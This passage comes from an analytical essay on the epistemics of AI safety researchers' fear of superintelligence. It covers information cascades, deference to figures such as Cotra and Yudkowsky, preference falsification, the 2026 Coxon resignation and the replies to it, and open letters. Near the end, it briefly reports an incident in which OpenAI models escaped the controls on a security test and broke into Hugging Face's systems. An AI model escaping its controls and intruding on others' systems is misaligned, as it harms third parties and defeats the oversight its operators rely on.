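Cascades should also be easy to break, because everybody knows they rest on little evidence. In the 1992 model, one new piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than each person's private evidence, can make people use their own evidence again. When private evidence is 75 per cent accurate, a group of 1,000 people has an 81 per cent chance of ending in the right cascade. If ten pieces of public evidence arrive along the way, on average, that chance rises to 98 per cent. So a belief that has survived a lot of relevant public evidence is less likely to be a mere cascade. Fear of superintelligence has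 persisted through several generations of AI systems, which counts in its favour if those systems could have shown it to be mistaken, but optimists and pessimists disagree about whether they could have.

Laboratory experiments partly support the model. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews studies in which volunteers took turns drawing privately from a bag and guessing its contents. The groups wasted information much as the theory predicts. Individuals trusted their own draws more than they should have, which helped the people after them, but they also gave too much weight to guesses made late in a cascade, which made the problem worse. In one experiment, evidence that should have broken a cascade did not always do so, so real cascades may be harder to break than the theory predicts.

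In the model, Ann and Bob each make one silent decision, but real researchers explain their reasons, argue and change their minds. The model also allows only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades generally disappear when people can choose from a continuous range and small differences in evidence show up in their choices. Someone who lowers her p(doom) from 20 to 17 per cent gives others some information, even if she still counts as worried. In principle, quoting probabilities therefore gives the field some protection against cascades. But people round their numbers heavily, and their most visible decisions, such as whether to take a job or fund a project, are still yes or no.

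### Agreeing too soon

In the cascade model, people receive evidence regardless of what they believe, but researchers have to look for it, and their beliefs determine where they look. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored the consequences in a series of computer simulations. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains these simulations with an example about doctors.

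An old drug works 50 per cent of the time. A new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she currently thinks is better, records the results and shares them with the colleagues she is connected to. They all then update their beliefs and prescribe again. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, they get no more evidence about it and never correct their mistake.

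Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found a consistent trade-off between a community's speed and its reliability. If doctors share all their results with each other, a run of bad luck with a new drug can discourage the whole group, even if the drug is better than the old one. If they hear from only a few colleagues, some of them miss the bad news, keep prescribing the drug and eventually discover that it is better. In one simulation with ten researchers, a fully connected group reached the right answer 89 per cent of the time, while a ring in which each heard from two neighbours was slower but reached it 97 per cent of the time.

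AI safety looks vulnerable to this kind of mistake because it has fairly few researchers and many of them read the same forums. If they all abandoned a line of research after a few disappointing results, nobody would find out whether those results were due to chance.

But the effect is fragile. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with six researchers and a new drug that worked 51 per cent of the time, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points, and at 53 per cent it vanished. They found that the ring helped only small groups with little data and a hard problem, and concluded that cutting communication is generally poor advice. Alignment may well be a hard problem in this sense, but nobody can measure how hard, so the field can't use the simulations to decide how much its members should talk.

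A more robust finding is that it helps when scientists try different approaches for a while. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, point out that whatever keeps scientists divided can also delay agreement on a theory that works. If superintelligence is dangerous and only a few years away, that delay could be very harmful.

The doctors also have an advantage over AI safety researchers, because they find out whether their patients recover. Nobody can try out a superintelligence many times and count how often it causes a disaster. We can therefore learn more from Zollman's simulations about how researchers choose between projects than about how they come to believe in the danger.

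Another group of models fits beliefs about the danger better. In these, people start with an opinion and repeatedly move towards the average of their contacts' opinions. They eventually agree, but they count the best-connected people's opinions many times, because those opinions reach them by several routes. Zollman reports two experiments in which groups' estimates drifted towards the first guesses of the members with the most connections. This does no harm if those members are also the most reliable, but for long-range questions about AI, few people have a track record that would show how reliable they are.

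### Who defers to whom

The best evidence of deference in the field concerns timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI or something like it will arrive. In 2022 Sam Clarke, a researcher on AI risk, suspected that the many dates in circulation came from perhaps ten people. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), he objected to people giving a figure like "median 2040" without saying where it came from. Someone who heard 2040 from five acquaintances could easily mistake one person's estimate for five separate ones.

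In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers included Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano and Yudkowsky.

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder. In 2020 she circulated a draft report that tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with several biological processes, including a human brain's learning over a lifetime and the whole of evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040. People understandably relied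 on the report, since it was long and careful, she stressed its uncertainties, and readers could change her assumptions and get their own dates.

People who changed Cotra's assumptions still relied on her work more than their answers showed. In one of Clarke's examples of an honest answer, an imaginary person puts his own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought and gets 2030. His forecast and hers look independent because the dates differ, but if it is a mistake to reason from brains to computers in this way, both are wrong for the same reason.

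The survey can't show how common deference is in the field, because its 91 respondents were people who saw the post and chose to answer. Clarke suspected it understated deference, because some of the less-cited people respondents named were probably deferring to the famous ones. He also wondered whether so many respondents named themselves partly because having one's own view sounds impressive. One reader admitted that even when he thought he had his own view, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had largely shaped it.

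People may not notice when they defer. A commenter on Clarke's first post argued that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, listeners believe the reasons persuaded them but are really using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke replied that he had often done this himself. If he and the commenter are right, many researchers who can recite the case for danger would sincerely say they had thought it through when they had actually deferred to someone else.

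People also introduce errors when they pass views on. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers made substantial errors in reporting how the group's forecasts had changed. (AI 2027 is the group's widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.) A reader who wanted to defer to the forecasters and relied on those articles could have adopted a view that the forecasters never held.

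### Yudkowsky's influence

When McLean asked his 17 AI safety experts an open question about the field's mistakes, eight said it was too insular and four said its members did too little independent thinking. Others may have agreed without mentioning either criticism. Those four thought many people simply adopted the views of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained of "hero worship". Another interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, thought many people were deferring without realising it.

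These leaders disagree about a great deal. Christiano's overall p(doom) is about half of Yudkowsky's, so people who follow them won't all arrive at the same number. Followers are more likely to absorb the views the leaders share, such as the idea that the main danger is a misaligned AI seizing control. Agreement on that point is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the disagreement about probabilities suggests that deference has limits.

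In 2025 researchers on LessWrong debated how to defer "gracefully" to others. The discussion began with a researcher who had once worked for MIRI on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. When people asked him around 2016 why he had picked that subject, he gave a chain of technical reasons about understanding and controlling AI. He now wished he had said that he was working on it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because he found it interesting and knew mathematics. The technical reasons were also true, but they made it look as if he had reached his judgement independently when he had largely borrowed it from Yudkowsky.

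He thought this had done real damage by leading Yudkowsky's early followers to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. They might have noticed this sooner if people had said "Yudkowsky thinks so", which others could have checked and disputed, instead of giving the impression that everyone thought so. He considered it impossible for people to stop deferring, so he asked only that they admit it.

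A long-standing member of the forum objected that the admission was not enough. He had thought several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements were wrong when Yudkowsky made them, and had said so in writing at the time. He argued that people about to devote their careers to the problem could have read Yudkowsky's explanations, looked for considerations Yudkowsky had missed and reached their own conclusions. The critic thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the problem but said people had deferred to him too much on the strategy for solving it. He wondered whether the reason was a halo effect or Yudkowsky's overconfident writing.

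Yudkowsky earned much of his authority on the danger of superintelligence by setting out the problem early and clearly. That gives outsiders some reason to trust his description of what could go wrong, but much less reason to trust his estimate of how likely it is. On another point, the former MIRI researcher reasonably answered that each of these strategic questions could take up a whole career, and that somebody just starting out could not have mastered them all.

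### A change of orthodoxy

For much of the 2010s, mathematical theory was the most distinctive work in AI safety, and MIRI was its centre. Its researchers studied idealised agents, asking for example how a perfectly rational machine should reason about itself or about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. They hoped to understand such agents before anyone built a powerful one. By the time of McLean's interviews, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer existing neural networks, had become the most popular research direction. Six interviewees favoured it and two opposed it, while four favoured testing models' behaviour from the outside. MIRI had announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

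Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who defended MIRI's older work, gave McLean an explanation. When MIRI did most of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. Once such models existed, experiments became much more informative. On this account, the field was right to change its mind because its circumstances had changed.

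In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent theory researcher, compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his account, someone who attacks the hardest part of alignment may have nothing to show after a year, while a colleague who measures something in an existing model has a paper, which makes it easier to get another grant and attract students. Over time most of the field ends up working on tractable problems, even though nobody has shown that they are the important ones.

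One reply is that theorists can also fool themselves, and for longer, because they don't test their ideas on real systems. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had made a similar point to McLean months earlier. He thought purely theoretical projects had not worked well in the past and expected the same of current ones, including Wentworth's. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's.

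Timing can't settle the dispute between Hubinger and Wentworth, because the same models that made experiments more informative also made them easier to publish. It would help to know whether findings about one generation of models reliably predict how the next will behave. If they do, the experiments that are easy to run are at least becoming more relevant to the danger of superintelligence. If they don't, Wentworth's explanation looks better.

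The field kept its conclusion while changing much of the reasoning behind it. Jamie Bernardi told McLean that people had once pictured AGI as an agent that reasons its way to intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems get most of their ability from enormous amounts of human data. He suggested that if such a system sought power, it might have learned to do so from people and not because of instrumental convergence. Turner said that Bostrom had been entirely mistaken to treat as inherent in training by reward the well-known danger of an AI that cares only about maximising its own reward.

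A conclusion that survives the loss of some of its arguments may have had other good arguments all along, or people may have inherited it from their predecessors. These explanations lead to different predictions about individuals. Someone who rebuilt the case for danger from new evidence would probably end up somewhat more or less concerned than before, while someone who inherited the conclusion would keep the same level of concern and look for new support. Nobody seems to have followed the same researchers for long enough to tell which happened.

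### Should anyone defer?

When researchers defer to one another, their consensus becomes less reliable as evidence for others, but deferring may still be an individual's best way to be right. Two works from 2017 set out the disagreement over deference.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, argued in his essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* that people should generally believe what the relevant experts believe, even when their own reasoning leads them to a different conclusion. Part of his case was that when two equally reliable people disagree, neither has a reason to prefer their own answer. If a thousand experts disagree with an amateur, the most likely explanation is that the amateur has missed something. That holds even if he finds his own argument compelling, because most people who are wrong also find theirs compelling.

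Yudkowsky took the other side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He accepted that it is foolish to bet against the price of a widely traded share, because thousands of people would profit from correcting it. But many institutions reward nobody for correcting a mistake. He believed that the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years and cost the country a fortune, and when the economy improved after the policy changed, he took that as confirmation. The central bankers knew far more economics than he did, but they did not lose their own money when they were wrong. He also described treating his wife's winter depression with far more light than standard light boxes provide, after finding no study that had tried it.

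The examples show less defiance of experts than they seem to. Yudkowsky had learned about Japanese monetary policy from economists who were already criticising it, so he had chosen between experts, and he explained why he trusted one group more. He also selected the examples himself, and a fair test would need a list of every time he had disagreed with the experts. He was right that outsiders can sometimes see why an institution would fail to notice its own mistakes, but anyone who dislikes an expert consensus can invent a story of that kind. People who reject climate science, for example, claim that scientists support the consensus to get grants.

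Lewis's advice is hard to apply to superintelligence because it doesn't settle which experts to follow. A modest person who followed the machine-learning researchers in Grace's surveys would put the risk at around 5 per cent, while one who followed the leaders at the Summit on Existential Security would put it at 25. Choosing between the two groups means judging who understands the question best, which is the kind of judgement that modesty was supposed to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky's advice doesn't help a layperson either if she can't follow the technical arguments and has no particular reason to think she can spot where the experts went wrong.

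Modesty also works less well the more people practise it. Suppose that one researcher privately puts the risk at 2 per cent and nine others put it at 20. If they all move to the group's average, each will say about 18 per cent. The average hasn't changed, but an outsider now sees ten experts in near-perfect agreement and can't tell that one of them found a reason to be much less worried. Lewis saw this problem and suggested that people keep two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes everyone else's views into account. They can share the first in discussion and act on the second.

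### Saying where a view came from

Clarke recommends that anyone who reports a timeline say whom they are deferring to and how, and that anyone who hears one ask. He thinks the same would help discussions of p(doom). In *Broad timelines*, one forecaster states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring, "to avoid deference cascades". Hinton, by contrast, lowers the figure he gives publicly to allow for his colleagues' views, though he at least says so.

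Researchers who defer to others can still give arguments. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter worried that if people only named their source, there would be nothing to debate. He suggested that they state the real cause of their belief and then give the best argument they know for the belief. Listeners can then challenge the argument without assuming that refuting it should change the speaker's mind.

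Groups can also collect opinions before members hear one another. The 1992 cascade paper noted that a society may do better if it hides early decisions until many people have made theirs. A research team could do this by asking everyone to write down an estimate before a meeting, or by having its most junior members speak first. McLean similarly asked his interviewees to answer from their own picture of the world and not defer to others. Surveys could also ask respondents how much time they had spent on the question and whose work had most influenced their answers. Readers could then give less weight to answers that all came from the same report.

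Outside review would help check claims that the whole community shares. The researcher who complained about blog posts wanted policymakers to rely on work that had passed peer review by technically qualified people outside the field. Early arguments about AI risk could hardly have met that standard, but he distinguished between investigating a claim and accepting it. A funder could reasonably pay someone to investigate an unreviewed argument even if a president should not yet act on it. Two of McLean's interviewees also wanted more contact with academia, because much safety research appears only on forums, where it circulates faster but gets less review.

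All these habits require people to know which of their views they have borrowed, and often they don't. The forecaster who tries to leave out deference admits that he can't fully separate it from the rest of his thinking, because he formed his views by talking to many people. Working things out for oneself also carries some prestige, so too many researchers would probably say in a survey that they had done so. It would be better to ask them to name the strongest objection to their view and explain what is wrong with it, which is difficult for anyone who has only borrowed the conclusion.

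## What experts say in private and in public

Some researchers publicly express views that differ from what they privately believe. When people do this because of social pressure, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people weigh the discomfort of lying against the penalty for honesty. The penalty usually shrinks as more people speak up, so a common view can stay hidden for years and then become public within weeks. His best-known example is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised even many of the dissidents who had worked for it.

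### How silence breaks

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of collective behavior, using riots as his main example. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before she will join in. Suppose 100 researchers all privately believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and their thresholds for saying so run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks unprompted, which leads the one with threshold 1 to speak, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the researcher with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to speak second, and everyone but the first researcher would stay silent.

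Both groups believe the same thing, and their average thresholds are almost identical, at 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second. But a journalist who counted public statements would find that everyone in the first group had expressed the belief and only one person in the second had. A change as small as one person taking a new job can make public opinion jump while private belief hardly moves.

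The model applies equally well to insincere statements. Some of the 100 could be doubters who start saying they are afraid once enough of their colleagues have said so.

The people in Granovetter's model, unlike those in an information cascade, may have formed their beliefs independently and waited to state them until others had spoken. A burst of agreement would then reveal evidence that already existed.

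### Pressure to keep quiet and pressure to sound alarmed

Before 2023, a machine-learning researcher who talked about AGI or human extinction risked looking foolish. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recalled that people thought the founders were insane when they announced that same year that they meant to build AGI. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk.

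If stigma was hiding worry that already existed, researchers should have admitted to it in surveys, where their colleagues would not see their answers. Grace's figures fit that explanation, because her median for an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016, when the subject was still faintly embarrassing, as in 2023, when public discussion had changed enormously. (It would also have stayed the same if respondents were just writing a comfortable number.)

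Employers can also discourage people from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. That summer Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said it was removing them.

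Some of the pressure is much gentler. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, he published a personal essay explaining why. He wrote that he spoke only for himself, but he had first shown the essay to communications staff at both organisations. Nothing suggests that they changed it, though a writer who expects such readers may leave things out.

In parts of the AI safety community and the labs, the pressure is probably to overstate the danger rather than understate it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, reports that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think people at the labs "operate with a religious energy". Lambert, an AI researcher, believes this atmosphere distorts how lab staff judge technical progress. This is second-hand testimony from people who mostly disagree with the staff they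 describe. But someone who privately put the risk at one in a thousand could find it awkward to say so to colleagues who had based their careers on a much higher estimate. Nobody seems to have measured how often people exaggerate their fear for this reason.

### The resignation and the replies

By September 2026 lab staff were voicing alarm in public, and more than a thousand had signed a joint statement in July. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

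A few hours after Clark's post, on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers chose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". In Kuran's terms, he was accusing them of preference falsification.

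Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces many of the replies with their timestamps. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post about his colleagues' beliefs. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Others replied over the next day or two, most with qualifications.

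| Person | Position | What they said | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight team at Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction, possibly within a few years, and senior staff worry most | "Or similarly bad outcomes"; wrote in a personal capacity |
| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Coxon's account was accurate | "Broadly" |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | The fear is common, and there is no viable scientific plan | Spoke of her own peers; wrote in a personal capacity |
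| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Humanity will be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes | Did not know his probability of literal extinction |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone | "Many", with no figure |
| Julie Steele | Safety team at OpenAI | The industry needs to slow down | Wrote in a personal capacity |

None of the statements in the table includes a probability. Most are about what AI "could" do, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could agree with them. Coxon's deadline was about 2030 and Hubinger's was 2036, so Hubinger could endorse Coxon's post while expecting events to move more slowly.

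Coxon's position was also milder than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He later told questioners online that a malevolent AI like the one in the *Terminator* films could appear "in the 2030s if we aren't careful", and that going more slowly could reduce the risk to zero.

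### Who rejected the warning

That Thursday, Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* notes that his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company. Neither his view of Anthropic's staff nor their view of the technology can be treated as neutral.

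The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the warning on technical grounds. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own. He attributes the summer's alarming incidents to one narrow kind of agent, which developers had given hacking tools, freed from the usual restrictions and left unsupervised for long periods. He thinks the companies could stop building these agents with almost no loss of revenue, and guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

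Security specialists were also less alarmed. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He admitted that alignment looked much harder to work on than his own subject. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously.

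Newport and Lambert reject the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone, but both accept that many lab employees sincerely believe it could.

### Disclosure or imitation

If the posts disclosed beliefs that people already held, there should be evidence of them from before 8 September, and there is plenty. Hubinger and Turner had worked on the problem for years, and Axios pointed out that Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had all publicly put the chance of extinction or something very bad at 10 per cent or more. So much was already public that "disclosure" is slightly misleading. Most of the people who replied were repeating to an enormous audience what they or their colleagues had been saying to a small one.

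Lichtenberg counts at least four comparable departures or mass statements since 2023. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's post made much the same argument but passed 170 million views within ten days. Lichtenberg suggests that growing hostility to data centres had prepared the public to listen. Lambert adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* and had probably asked campaigners to spread his posts. Lambert considers this normal practice but says nobody expected the posts to spread so widely.

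The new part of Coxon's claim, that senior people were more frightened in private than in public, is also the hardest to check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) offers some support. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". But neither Coxon nor the reporters could say how large the gap was. Coxon also wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with his statement about what "the people building AI" believe.

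Imitation probably affected when people spoke. Wolfe was replying to Hubinger's post rather than Coxon's, and speaking must have been easier once a senior employee at another lab had done so. But someone merely copying Hubinger would have had little reason to say that he did not know what probability he would give to extinction.

Imitation better explains what happened among the public. Lichtenberg cites Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. The huge audience for Coxon's post is no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

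### The marketing objection

Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 both companies had called for a global slowdown and filed to sell shares to the public within the same fortnight. By September, Anthropic was weeks from marketing an offering that might value it at $2 trillion. Critics reasoned that a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and that investors would want a share of it. They also suspected the big labs of inviting regulation that would entrench them.

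Hubinger's post was poor marketing for Anthropic's share offering, however. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company listed on 19 November, its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture. A company making that pitch wants investors to believe that its technology is powerful and carefully managed. Its head of alignment science had instead announced that nobody there had a plan for controlling superintelligence. Hall observed that no public relations team would have approved the post. It also helped put the offering at risk, because David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, demanded that it be paused pending an investigation. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing.

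Anthropic's prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weaker evidence of what anyone believes. Companies must list the risks to their business before they sell shares, and investors can sue if an important one is missing, so lawyers tend to include even remote dangers. Still, in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) found more than 90 pages of risks and reported that no other company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), though these figures don't show whether investors would have paid more or less without the warnings.

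A subtler version of the marketing objection, and one that is harder to answer, is that a company can benefit from its employees' posts without writing them. It only has to tolerate posts that make its models sound formidable and discourage those that make them sound mediocre. The public would then see a slanted sample of what employees think, even if every employee were sincere.

Amodei answers doubts about Anthropic's sincerity by pointing to decisions that cost it money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's exchange with a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei's examples include supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its decision to drop a commitment to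 slow down unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs to Anthropic were substantial, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The exchange is mostly about whether Anthropic acts on its fears, which it could fail to do even if its staff were very afraid.

### Coxon's shares

Coxon's own finances are easier to assess. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. If he had waited two more months, his first shares would have vested shortly before the company went public. Someone who wanted to profit by exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models would almost certainly have waited.

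He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in how people saw the industry. But he accused OpenAI in the same posts, and the slowdown he wanted would more likely lower the shares' value than raise it. He may have hoped for attention or a new career, although he later said he had no idea what he would do next.

Coxon gave up unvested shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote but hardly any evidence that he was right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs. His decision also shows little about the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo reasonably asked whether they would do so when the share offering brought in billions.

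### How common the fear is

Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon, according to a CNN report quoted by Slashdot. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so even 50 supporters there would be less than 1 per cent of its staff. Most of the best-known supporters also worked on safety, so they were unusually likely to share his fears. But the thousands who said nothing did not necessarily disagree. Some probably worried about their jobs, while doubters may not have wanted to contradict frightened colleagues in front of a hundred million people.

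An unnamed researcher who had recently left a lab told CNN that a majority of people in the community "would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". That may well be true, but "some chance" includes even very small probabilities. Lambert estimates that a "substantial group" at the frontier labs holds views like Coxon's, but isn't sure whether it is a majority.

Hubinger appears to be more worried than most machine-learning researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that Hubinger's figure was close to the 10 per cent median that Grace found when she asked about loss of control. But Hubinger's figure covered only the next ten years, while Grace's question set no time limit.

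Marks's remark that more senior employees are more concerned could mean that people worry more as they learn more. But senior employees may already have been more worried when they joined. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and early employees have had the most time to become senior. Senior staff may also find it easier to admit their fears because their positions are more secure.

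Political scientists use list experiments to measure beliefs that people hesitate to admit. A researcher could randomly split a lab's staff into two groups and show one group four ordinary statements about work. The other group would see the same four and a fifth, such as "AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody would reveal an opinion on any one of them. If the first group agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40 per cent of staff would hold the belief. The researcher could then compare that figure with the share who endorse the statement under their own names to see how much people hide or exaggerate their fear.

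### Whether the fear is justified

Even knowing exactly what lab staff believe would only partly settle how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that most lab researchers privately fear extinction. She would put the danger at 12 per cent if that is true and 8 per cent if it is false, so her overall estimate is 10 per cent. The two figures are close because she thinks labs hire people already inclined to believe in AI's power and its risks. If the September posts make her 90 per cent sure that most researchers are afraid, her estimate rises only to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8 = 11.6 per cent.

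A second reader trusts the insiders' judgement much more. He would put the danger at 20 per cent if he knew that most of them were afraid, and at 2 per cent if he knew otherwise. The same news raises his estimate from 11 per cent to 18.2 per cent. Both readers have learned the same thing about what insiders believe, but they disagree about how much more likely insiders are to be afraid if the danger is real, which they can't learn from the posts.

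Insiders' fear would be stronger evidence if it came from something that outsiders have not seen. Because lab staff work with unreleased models, Axios thought it would be reckless to ignore them, though it conceded that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". But some of what alarmed Coxon was already public. He told *Wired* that he spoke out partly because of an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped the controls on a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anyone who counts that incident as evidence of danger, and then counts Coxon's reaction to it as further evidence, is counting much of it twice.

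## How open letters and official reports declare a consensus

Coxon and the colleagues who backed him in September 2026 each chose their own words, so readers could see where they differed. When many people put their names to one document, readers can no longer see most of those differences. The organisers of an open letter write a text and then collect signatures. An official report goes through revisions in response to reviewers, and some official bodies also need governments to approve the result.

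Wording affects how many people will sign a letter. Suppose 900 of 1,000 experts think the danger deserves serious work, and 100 of those 900 also want companies to stop development. If people sign only what they believe, a letter that makes only the first point could collect 900 signatures, while one that also demands a stop could collect only 100. Organisers who want a long list therefore have a reason to keep the wording general. Letters also don't list the people who declined, so readers can't tell from 900 signatures whether the organisers approached 1,000 experts or 10,000.

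### Four open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was long and covered propaganda, job losses, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization".

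For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a university course paper, Struckman and Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They heard from 37 and spoke to 21. The signatories wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, or thought a public appeal would give cautious companies an excuse to go more slowly. Almost none had signed in the hope of getting a pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes in the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of the text.

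The sample is small, and people who signed with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. But everyone who replied thought AI was moving too fast, so the signatures are fair evidence for a loose version of the slowdown claim, though poor evidence for anything more specific in the letter.

Anyone could sign the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. The institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) describes the signatories as more than 30,000 "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders".

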